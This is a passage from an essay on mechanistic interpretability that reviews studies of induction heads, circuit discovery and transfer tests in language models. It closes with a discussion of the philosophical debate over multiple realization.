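The last assumption is the largest simplification, because real models have to learn what each head writes. The main analysis also leaves out neurons. Musat and colleagues prove that a model that starts with this simple structure keeps it throughout training, but they show only by experiment that models that start without it move toward it.

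All three circuits use the same algorithm, so they differ only in location, the mildest of the three grades. Larger models have many more possible locations. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that could in principle form the circuit. Most models also have several heads per layer, so two circuits can share a layer without using the same head. The sharp competition in the three-layer model might therefore be much weaker in a language model.

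### When memorizing works too

A model can also fail to form an induction circuit because something else already reduces its loss. In the two-layer model of Musat and colleagues, $\delta$ grows first, because memorizing common pairs takes only one step. Once the model predicts those pairs well, they produce almost no error signal for training the induction circuit. Musat and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, memorization multiplies this signal by

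$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of queries with rare tokens, which the model can't memorize, and $f_v$ is the share of common tokens whose partner in the text differs from the usual one. If both are 10 percent, the signal falls to 19 percent of what it would otherwise be, and the induction circuit forms later. Repeating the relevant pair in the text has the opposite effect, and increases the signal in proportion to the number of repetitions.

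In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that memorization can replace the induction circuit. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by ten-state Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. The training data came from $K$ chains with different probabilities of moving between states. Each sequence used only one chain, so $K$ measures how diverse the data are.

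The models used four strategies, depending on $K$ and on how long they had trained. All began by predicting each state according to how often it had occurred in the sequence so far. When $K$ was below about 94, the models then learned to recognize which training chain a sequence came from, at first from the frequencies of single states and later from pairs of neighboring states. When $K$ was above that, they instead suddenly formed an induction head. The head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages over what followed them, so it also works on chains the model has never seen.

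For intermediate values of $K$, the induction head was only temporary. With enough training, the model memorized the chains and went back to recognizing them. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this doesn't happen when $K$ exceeds about 7,000, because the model can't store all the chains.

The more advanced recognition strategy uses a circuit with the following steps:

- A first-layer head attends to the previous state.
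- Neurons encode the previous and current states as a pair.
- A second-layer head averages these pair codes over the whole sequence, which produces a vector that identifies the chain.
- More neurons combine this vector with the current state to predict the next one.

Gibson and colleagues tested this with an interchange intervention. They took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model was reading a sequence from another. The model's predictions then followed the first chain.

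This circuit also solves the training task, but it isn't another way of producing induction behavior. It fails on new chains, whereas induction should work for any A and B. On a familiar chain, it can also predict B after A even when "A B" hasn't yet occurred in the sequence. Both circuits contain a head that attends to the previous state, so finding such a head doesn't show which circuit a model has learned.

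The same design may be able to do real induction, however. Using a simplified model, Gibson and colleagues show that with some architectures, encoding, averaging and decoding pairs can also generalize optimally to new chains. This might work if each pair had its own direction in the stream. The average would then record how often each pair had occurred, and neurons could look up the pairs that begin with the current state. This would be a different algorithm, because no head would search for an earlier A. But ten states make only 100 possible pairs, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens makes 2.5 billion, so it is hard to see how a language model could use this method for arbitrary tokens. The result shows that induction can be realized this way, but not that language models do it.

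Near the threshold, identical training data can lead to different circuits. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models with $K = 94$ that differed only in their random starting weights. Some formed an induction head fairly quickly, others still had none after 50,000 training steps, and very few fell in between. They explain this as a race in which the first circuit to predict well reduces the error signal for the other. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Making memorization easier, by indicating which chain each sequence came from, raised the threshold about tenfold.

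### Why the standard wiring keeps winning

Away from the threshold, the outcome is much more predictable, and Gibson and colleagues can partly explain why. They reduced the transformer to a version with eight parameters and a set of learned preferences for attending at particular distances. In this version, the second head can match either the current state or the first head's output at the current position with either the state or the first head's output at earlier positions. Of these four combinations, only K-composition grew during training. The first head's preference for the previous state grew with it.

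Both changes start from slight regularities in the data. A chain is a little more likely than chance to return to the state it has just left, so attending to the previous state helps from the beginning. Matching helps because the first head initially averages over all the states so far. If B often follows A, the average at B's position contains slightly more of A than usual. A second head that matches A with these averages therefore attends a little more to B, which improves its predictions.

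These pushes come from the data, not the random starting weights, so they act in the same direction in every run. They are weaker for longer sequences, where the circuit takes longer to form. Once both changes are large enough, they reinforce each other and the loss drops suddenly.

This is a plausible reason for separately trained models to arrive at the same algorithm. However, the reduced model has no positional information in its residual stream, so it couldn't have learned pointer arithmetic. The experiment by Musat and colleagues is more informative on that point.

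### Similar scores, different effects

Even when models have similar induction heads, removing those heads can have very different effects. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) compared eight small open models in *Reading Without a Reader*. Each model's highest induction score was between 0.869 (Pythia-70m) and 0.978 (Pythia-160m), while a random head would score about 0.011. He then set the output of the top-scoring head to zero and compared the effect on copying with that of removing each of 24 random heads.

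The effect was clearly larger in three models, at 9.6 standard deviations above the random average in OPT-125m, 4.3 in Pythia-160m and 2.1 in Pythia-410m. In the GPT-2 models, it was weak or statistically insignificant. Models with higher top scores tended to benefit more from context (rank correlation 0.57), but with only eight models this could easily be chance ($p = 0.14$).

A finding such as "removing the top induction head impairs copying" doesn't carry over from one model to the next, even though the scores do. The GPT-2 models may have more heads that copy in parallel, as Wang's results for GPT-2 medium suggest, or later heads may have partly compensated for the removed head. The difference therefore isn't good evidence that the models use different algorithms.

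Saldaña Ulloa also removed the whole MLP block in the top head's layer, which did at least as much damage as removing the head. In Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. But neurons in that layer may have many other uses, so this doesn't show that they do part of the matching or copying.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

Much of the interest in induction heads comes from the idea that they enable few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this idea in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

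Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task instead of copying a token. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much more likely the right answer became. A head that scores highly has supplied information about the task that the shuffled examples no longer contain.

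The top 2 percent of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2 percent by function-vector score. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores.

Yin and Steinhardt found that removing heads with high induction scores lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads had only a small effect, and in models with more than a billion parameters the effect was about the same as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably when they spared the top induction heads. The difference in importance between the two kinds of head grew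 with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the large accuracy drops Crosbie and Shutova found came mostly from heads with both properties. The tasks may also matter, since Crosbie and Shutova's letter patterns probably depend more on literal matching than most of the 19 language tasks here.

Yin and Steinhardt's results contradict Olsson and colleagues less directly than they may seem to. Yin and Steinhardt also used the earlier paper's measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger. Using earlier text to predict later tokens and learning a task from examples are different abilities that depend on different heads.

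Individual heads also changed roles during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that function-vector heads might combine induction with something else, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that function-vector heads without high induction scores are important too.

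How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on whether its layers are duplicated or reused. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary models with models that begin training with a few layers and repeatedly duplicate some of them, and with models that run the same layers more than once. Removing heads with high induction scores reduced few-shot performance more in both of these kinds of model than in the ordinary ones. In the models with duplicated layers, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that had already done induction early in training, and several induction heads in the same model began as copies of each other.

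### Does more induction mean better learning?

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training a model to copy should improve its few-shot learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by adding copying exercises to the training data of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the original or reversed order. At first, about half of the texts came with an exercise, and this share gradually fell to zero. Training used the same amount of computation for all models of a given size, with or without exercises.

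The exercises made little difference on standard few-shot benchmarks. On simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. The exercises also made all the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

Sabry and Belz say that the exercises reliably increased induction activity, but their results are more mixed. In the two smaller model sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had the earlier and stronger heads. Twelve of its heads scored above zero, compared with 6 in the best model trained with exercises. Exercises with reversed copies produced almost no heads for copying backwards. This suggests that what training produces depends on more than the patterns in the data.

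They then removed the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in performance on the simpler tasks, first for induction heads and then for random ones.

| Training data | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward copies | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
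| With reversed copies | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

At every model size, removing induction heads did the most damage to the model trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few induction heads that the model depends on, while the exercises produce a more redundant set that the model depends on less.

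The comparison with random heads makes this less certain. At the middle size, removing induction heads reduced performance by 10.4 points more than removing random heads in the model trained on natural text, but by 14.1 points more in the model with forward copies. At 1 billion parameters, this gap was only about 2 points larger in the natural-text model than in the model with reversed copies (15.5 against 13.6). Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its performance by 17 percent, so some of these differences may be noise.

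Some of the heads that Sabry and Belz removed may also have been function-vector heads with high induction scores, which is the problem that Yin and Steinhardt identified. The simpler tasks come from the research that introduced function vectors. Repeating the ablations without removing those heads would show how much of the damage came from losing induction.

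## How can two mechanisms be told apart from two descriptions of one?

Researchers often compare mechanisms by comparing circuits, the sets of components and connections that are enough to do a task. But two circuits can consist of different components and still use the same mechanism. Suppose a model has eight identical induction heads like the four in the earlier example, so that any four of them are enough to predict B almost with certainty. The model then has 70 four-head circuits for induction, one for each way to choose four heads from eight. Some of these circuits have no heads in common, even though all eight heads do the same thing.

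### Why one task has many circuits

Automated methods usually find circuits by pruning. They treat the model as a graph in which an edge connects each component to every later component that reads its output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, which visits the edges one at a time. It replaces the signal on each edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and permanently removes the edge if the model's output hardly changes. In the eight-head model, a method like this would remove heads until the prediction began to get worse, leaving whichever four it examined last.

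The search order matters in trained models too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on the name task in GPT-2 small and varied the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

They then used a different search that penalized edges it had already chosen, and found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. Each circuit always ranked the correct name above the incorrect one, even with every other edge set to zero. The two circuits shared 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance. Over 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

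Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads. But their mathematical explanation applies equally well to eight identical heads. The edges' contributions add up, so many different subsets of edges have nearly the same total, and each subset gives the right answer if the correct name is far enough ahead. Low overlap between these subsets is therefore weak evidence that they implement different algorithms.

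One of their circuits does suggest a different algorithm. Its three edges lead from the input through the first MLP block to the values of L10H7, and from there to the output. On its own, this circuit is right 86.7 percent of the time. Nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so its attention can't depend on the text, and it presumably averages over all the tokens. L10H7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. "John" appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the head would lower "John" more, which would solve the task by counting names.

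A pruned model can solve a task in a way that the full model doesn't, so it's unclear whether the intact model uses this rule. In the intact model, L10H7 attends mostly to "Mary" and makes the correct answer less likely. Removing any two of the three edges from this model reduced its accuracy to about 31 percent, so the edges matter, but perhaps for another reason.

### Counting every explanation

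*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that circuits aren't unique, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An exhaustive search found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each neuron in a circuit can often stand for more than one logic gate, such as AND or OR, and the circuits averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each.

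The paper also tried the reverse approach of starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry it out. It tested only two algorithms for XOR but found 159 ways to map them onto the network, with at least one for each algorithm. All of them passed every interchange intervention. Interchange interventions can therefore support two incompatible algorithms if the experimenter can choose afterwards which neurons represent which step.

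As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models have far more components but also far more to learn, so these results are hard to extrapolate to them.

The counts also include differences that matter little here, because the paper treats two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. The paper also discusses whether uniqueness matters, since several explanations could be equally good for predicting or controlling a model. But anyone who claims that a model has a second induction mechanism needs a test that distinguishes a different algorithm from the same algorithm in different components.

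### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied such a test to induction behavior. Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target token, ten other tokens, and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target. In four conditions, they took all the tokens in a prompt from a single band, based on how often each token occurs in Pythia's training data, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition sampled tokens from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

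Three ACDC runs per condition, each with new prompts, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters produced 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy. Removing a circuit's edges from the model nearly eliminated copying.

At first, the circuits seemed to specialize. In the four larger models, circuits for rare tokens had more edges. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1 percent accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were 71.7 percent accurate on the rarer bands. Circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands.

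Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared in all five conditions, which they call the universal core, and added the extra edges from one condition at a time. If the extra edges from the rare-token condition did something specific to rare tokens, they should mainly improve accuracy on rare tokens. In the table below, overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number in either circuit, and gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

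| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Core's share of circuit accuracy | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

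The extra edges helped almost as much on other conditions as on their own. The ratio of the two gains, called transfer efficiency, ranged from 81 to 97 percent. The edges' gains on their own conditions equal the whole gap between the core and full circuits, so the test effectively measures how well full circuits transfer.

The universal core's poor performance in the largest model isn't evidence of specialization. If two edges can substitute for each other, different runs will keep different ones, and neither will appear in every circuit. In the eight-head model, two circuits could even have an empty core. When Makou and colleagues kept the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, this larger core recovered at least 99 percent of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

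Repeated runs on the same band differed almost as much as runs on different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three runs. Yet each circuit was about as accurate on prompts from another run as on prompts from its own run, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Without these repeats, it would have been easy to mistake the variation between runs for an effect of token frequency.

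The shared edges also look like the standard circuit. Previous-token heads were especially common in the universal core. In every model above 70 million parameters, so were heads with the typical induction attention pattern. In Pythia-1.4b, the core included all 25 of these induction heads. Their weights were more strongly coupled to earlier previous-token heads through K-composition than the weights of other heads in the same layers were. This adds some evidence for K-composition in larger models, although the weights show only that the connection is available.

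### Keeping an edge or keeping a component

A circuit's apparent accuracy depends on which edges the experimenter leaves intact. In an edge-level evaluation, only the chosen edges carry information from the original prompt. Many studies use a looser evaluation, which Makou and colleagues call source-level, that keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes at least one of them.

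A core can score much higher on a source-level test than on an edge-level test. For the universal core of Pythia-1.4b, edge-level accuracy was about 12 percent, and source-level accuracy was 85 points higher because the source-level test restored many connections that the search had removed. In Pythia-70m, the difference was 22 points. A source-level test can therefore suggest that a small core explains a behavior when the model also needs other connections.

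### A control with two real rules

A negative result means little if the method can't detect real differences. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of each prompt indicated which to use. One rule was induction, and the other required the model to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorized in training.

Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. Before extracting any circuits, the researchers had therefore established that these six models used different components for the two rules.

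The same procedure then separated the rules. Circuits from repeated runs on one rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the average transfer efficiency between them was −0.06, which means the extra edges for one rule slightly hurt performance on the other.

This control is good evidence that the method can separate induction from memorization, but it doesn't show that the method can separate two kinds of induction, which is much harder. A head that uses K-composition and one that uses Q-composition could both attend to B and copy it in the same way, and differ only in how they find it.

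The circuits from the Pythia models can show that one head feeds another, but not whether it feeds the keys or the queries. The graph for Pythia-160m has 11,467 edges, which is exactly the number we get by counting each head as a single destination. With separate edges into each head's queries, keys and values, it would have 32,347.

Makou and colleagues also state that they didn't test for specialization at particular token positions or in features within a component. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all positions together, so it can't detect whether two conditions use the same edge at different positions. Their transfer test could also miss advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

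They did find a statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for circuits tested on their own condition. They attributed this advantage to their ablation method, because it disappeared when they set removed signals to zero. In the three largest models, however, zero ablation left almost no copying to compare. The result is more convincing for Pythia-160m, where the extra edges still raised accuracy by 12.7 points both on their own condition and on others.

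In another test, they replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a different prompt. In the four larger models, at the best layer, the prediction followed the other prompt at least 94 percent of the time. It hardly mattered whether both prompts came from the same frequency band. But the best layer was usually late in the model, where the stream may already contain the answer. This is good evidence that the models represent answers from different bands in the same way, but weak evidence that they use the same mechanism to compute them.

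The study's main conclusion still holds. Token frequency doesn't seem to determine which copying mechanism Pythia uses. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found circuits that differed in structure but transferred well. Neither experiment rules out a second induction mechanism that works alongside the first on every kind of token.

### When circuits don't transfer

Other changes to a task do produce circuits that fail to transfer. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created several variants of each of four tasks, with different wording, difficulty or subject matter. They extracted a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested it on related variants. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

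$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the signal on every edge replaced by one from another prompt. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
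| Names (Mary and John) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The last task is induction, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. This agrees with the results for Pythia and extends them to two models with more than 7 billion parameters. But each model had only three variants of the task, all involving literal copying, so none would have separated token heads from concept heads.

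Most of the failures were in one direction only, which might mean that one circuit contains everything the other needs plus something extra, as the larger circuits for rare tokens in Pythia seem to. Failure in both directions is stronger evidence that two variants depend on different parts of the model, but it doesn't establish that they use different algorithms. One set of heads might follow the same steps for nearby tokens as another set does for distant ones. The threshold for a failure allowed for random variation between test prompts, but not between repeated extractions.

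Successful transfer, conversely, does not prove that there is only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues extracted a single circuit from a mix of addition prompts and box prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as that of the circuits for the separate tasks. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit evidently combined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its faithfulness alone. Similarly, if every induction circuit contained both a token route and a concept route, the circuits would transfer perfectly despite containing two mechanisms.

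Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, describe a case closer to induction that no one has tested for transfer. Pythia-1.4b often falls into loops when it continues a human-written sentence. Mahaut and Franzon collected these loops, then started new prompts with two copies of the repeated passage. The model produced the same loop both times. Its confidence was high from the first repetition when it continued the human-written sentence, but started much lower and rose quickly when the prompt began with the two copies.

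Some of the heads that promoted the loop also differed between the two situations. L4H4 and L9H9 promoted it in both, although after ordinary text they became fully active only once it contained about two copies of the passage. L8H12 promoted the loop after ordinary text but counteracted it in the other prompts, while L10H2 promoted it only in those prompts. One explanation is that the shared heads perform induction and something else starts the loop before there is anything to copy.

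This would be a real difference of mechanism, but it may be a difference between induction and ordinary prediction. Mahaut and Franzon measured what each head's output favored, but didn't ablate heads or exchange states between the two situations, so it is unclear which of these heads the loops depend on.

### Same accuracy, different number of heads

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models by the size of each model's smallest sufficient circuit. They replaced the outputs of a set of components with those from a second prompt that had a different right answer. The set counted as sufficient if the model then gave the second prompt's answer more than 90 percent of the time.

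Thirty small recurrent networks learned to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, all with 100 percent accuracy. The smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. On the name task, GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of five models with the same architecture needed two. With the threshold at 95 percent, models that differed only in their random seed needed either two or three.

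A difference in circuit size does not by itself show that two models use different mechanisms. Suppose one model has three copying heads that each add 5 to the right logit, and another has two that each add 7.5. Both reach a logit of 15 and the same accuracy, and all five heads work in the same way. Circuit size also depends on the threshold. In one language model, the circuit size at the 95 percent threshold went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, although accuracy stayed about the same.

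The study is more useful for showing what evidence a claim about circuits needs. A researcher needs only one example to show that some set of two heads is enough, but must rule out every smaller set to show that two is the minimum. A diagram of a working circuit supports only the claim that its heads are enough. In the largest audits, ruling out all single heads took about a thousand interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

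He and colleagues also prove a minimum for how many trials a claim needs on average:

$$\text{trials} \geq \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate, and $D^*$ is the information one trial of the best experimental design gives against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. If the available interventions can't distinguish the two mechanisms, $D^*$ is zero and no number of trials is enough. Researchers can estimate $D^*$ from a small pilot. He and colleagues preregistered 223 claims about seven instruction-tuned models, along with the number of trials they expected each claim to need. They confirmed 220 of the claims, and 89 percent of the trial counts fell within the predicted range.

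### A test for "the same algorithm"

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This definition avoids comparing individual circuits.

By this criterion, the two routes to induction are different interpretations, because the toy K-composition model never retrieves a position and so doesn't implement pointer arithmetic. But if we reduced both to "predict what followed the earlier copy", every induction model would implement both, and the difference would disappear. As Sun and Toneva acknowledge, whether there are two mechanisms depends on which intermediate steps the descriptions include.

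Their test, called congruity, doesn't require anyone to write the algorithm down. For each of two models, they make variants by changing components that don't affect the task. They then check whether each model's internal states resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. If two models use different algorithms, a model should almost always be closer to its own variant. If they use the same algorithm, the other model should be closer about half the time. The score is

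$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

where $s$ is the number of times a model was closer to its own variant in $n$ rounds, with one comparison for each model per round. It is 0 if this always happens and 1 if it happens half the time.

To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva hand-built six transformers, each using a different algorithm to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. The researchers made 100 versions of each transformer, all at least 96 percent accurate. Versions of the same algorithm scored high against one another, different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and sorting algorithms scored 0.01 against counting ones.

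On the name task, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier research also found different circuits in the two families. However, the families differ in their training data and position encodings, which might affect internal states even if the algorithm were the same. The test also requires a known circuit, since the experimenter has to know which components are safe to change. No one has yet applied it to induction.

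### Testing for a second induction mechanism

The following steps would test whether some induction heads in a GPT-2 model use pointer arithmetic, as Olsson and colleagues reported without giving measurements.

1. Fix the level of description. Both candidates should specify what information the model stores, where, and which part of the induction head reads it. Here, the choice is between a token identity that the keys read at B's position and a pointer that the queries read at the end of the text. Differences in which heads do the work don't count. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend also stating the quantity to measure, the interventions allowed, and the explanations that those interventions can't separate. They point out that ablating a circuit reveals an effect on behavior, but not a unique location for it.

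2. Predict an intervention on which the candidates disagree. The interchange interventions described earlier for the two routes do this. The researcher should choose the location and the threshold before seeing the results. Suppose the claim is that inserting a different pointer changes the copied token more than half the time. With a 5 percent error rate, the bound of He and colleagues gives a minimum of about 8 trials on average if the true rate is 90 percent, but about 600 if it is 55 percent.

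3. Test transfer. The researcher should extract circuits several times from texts where A has occurred once and from texts where it has occurred several times, since the two routes respond differently to repeated matches. The graph needs separate edges for queries, keys and values, and preferably for different positions. Each circuit should then face the other kind of text in an edge-level evaluation. If circuits fail in both directions, they depend on different parts, and the interventions in step 2 can show whether the algorithm differs too. If they transfer, each might still contain both routes, so the same interventions are necessary.

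4. Include a positive control. The whole procedure should first separate small transformers that use only K-composition from ones that use only pointer arithmetic. Small models tend to learn K-composition even when pointers are available, so the researcher would probably have to build the pointer models by hand. Some of the control models should use both routes at once, because removing either route from such a model may have little effect on copying.

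## Is the unit that supports prediction a mechanism or a function?

Suppose a researcher has worked out how the induction heads of GPT-2 small find the token they copy, and some heads in a new model then score high on the same test for induction heads. How much the researcher already knows about the new heads depends on whether the old finding applies to anything that copies B after A, to anything that does so by the same algorithm, or only to models with the same wiring as GPT-2 small. Philosophers have argued over the same choice for pain, money and perception since the 1960s, and much of what they said applies here with little change.

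In Goodman's example, every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, so a perfect record can't decide which category to generalize over. His answer was to trust entrenched predicates, meaning those that people have already used in many successful predictions. Unlike "green", which has been in use for centuries, "induction head" dates from 2021, so we need some other reason to expect that what is true of some induction heads will be true of the rest.

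### Money and pain

In a 1967 paper, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, quotes the main passage. Putnam says that anyone who identifies pain with a physical-chemical state has to find one that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He argued that there is no such state.

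Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the point to every science above physics. His example is Gresham's law in economics, which holds that people hoard the more valuable of two kinds of money if both have the same face value. People can pay with wampum, dollar bills, or checks, so a physical description that covered all payments would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated cases joined by "or". Fodor thinks that whether the payments have anything physical in common is irrelevant to whether the law is true and to how well the evidence confirms it.

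Fodor held that a predicate picks out a natural kind of a science if it appears in that science's laws. Many events consist of something moving to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law mentions them as such. "Is a monetary exchange" does appear in a law, even though nothing in physics corresponds to it. By the same reasoning, "shows induction behavior" could appear in true generalizations about language models even if the models' circuits had nothing in common.

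### Kim's argument from jade

Kim accepts for the sake of argument that pain has many realizers, but he draws the opposite conclusion. His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose millions of green samples seem to confirm the law "jade is green", but we learn from the records that every one of them was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite. Kim concludes that the supposed law about jade is only two separate laws joined together.

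Kim reasons that such a category would make confirmation too easy. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 patients with arthritis. Every one of them also has "arthritis or lupus". If we could generalize over that category, the records would support giving ibuprofen to lupus patients, although none of the 50,000 had lupus. A category can include an "or" and still support generalization. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but we can generalize about emeralds because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter.

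Kim argues that pain, like jade, isn't a scientific kind if its physical realizers differ causally. Sciences classify things by their causal powers, and he argues that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. Suppose random sharp pains make people anxious because of how human brains work. That gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians whose pains have a different physical basis. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, similarly writes that if psychological predicates name multiply realized functional properties, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology are different sciences.

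Kim's argument about pain also applies to induction. The toy K-composition and Q-composition heads described earlier copy the same token from X A B Y A, but they react differently to interventions. If an experimenter swaps two position vectors only in the later head's keys, the Q route copies Y and the K route still copies B. By Kim's standard, they are therefore different causal kinds. If all the induction heads researchers have studied closely use K-composition, the findings are not evidence about heads that use pointer arithmetic, even if both types pass the standard test.

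Kim thinks psychology is still possible, with a separate theory for each type of structure, such as one for humans and another for reptiles. But he allows that a single system might have alternative mechanisms for one function, so even these narrower categories can be mixed. Llama-2-7b seems to be such a case, because it can copy English words with either its token heads or its concept heads. A finding about "whatever copies words in Llama-2-7b" could then have the same problem as a finding about jade.

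### Why different realizers can still be alike

According to Block, Fodor's main point in his 1997 reply to Kim was that only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas pain could have realizers that don't yet exist, such as silicon ones. Block seems right that this difference makes Fodor's problem worse. If evidence about jadeite doesn't carry over to nephrite, the only other kind of jade, it is hard to see why evidence about one realizer of pain would carry over to an unlimited number of unknown ones.

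Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, discusses a different part of the same reply, where Fodor admitted that he didn't know why huge numbers of particles, each obeying only physical laws, should produce stable regularities at higher levels. Loewer reads him as holding that the laws of the special sciences exist over and above those of physics, and finds this view "immensely implausible". He contrasts it with a milder view, on which physics fixes everything but a biologist can still confirm Mendel's laws without knowing how physics makes them true.

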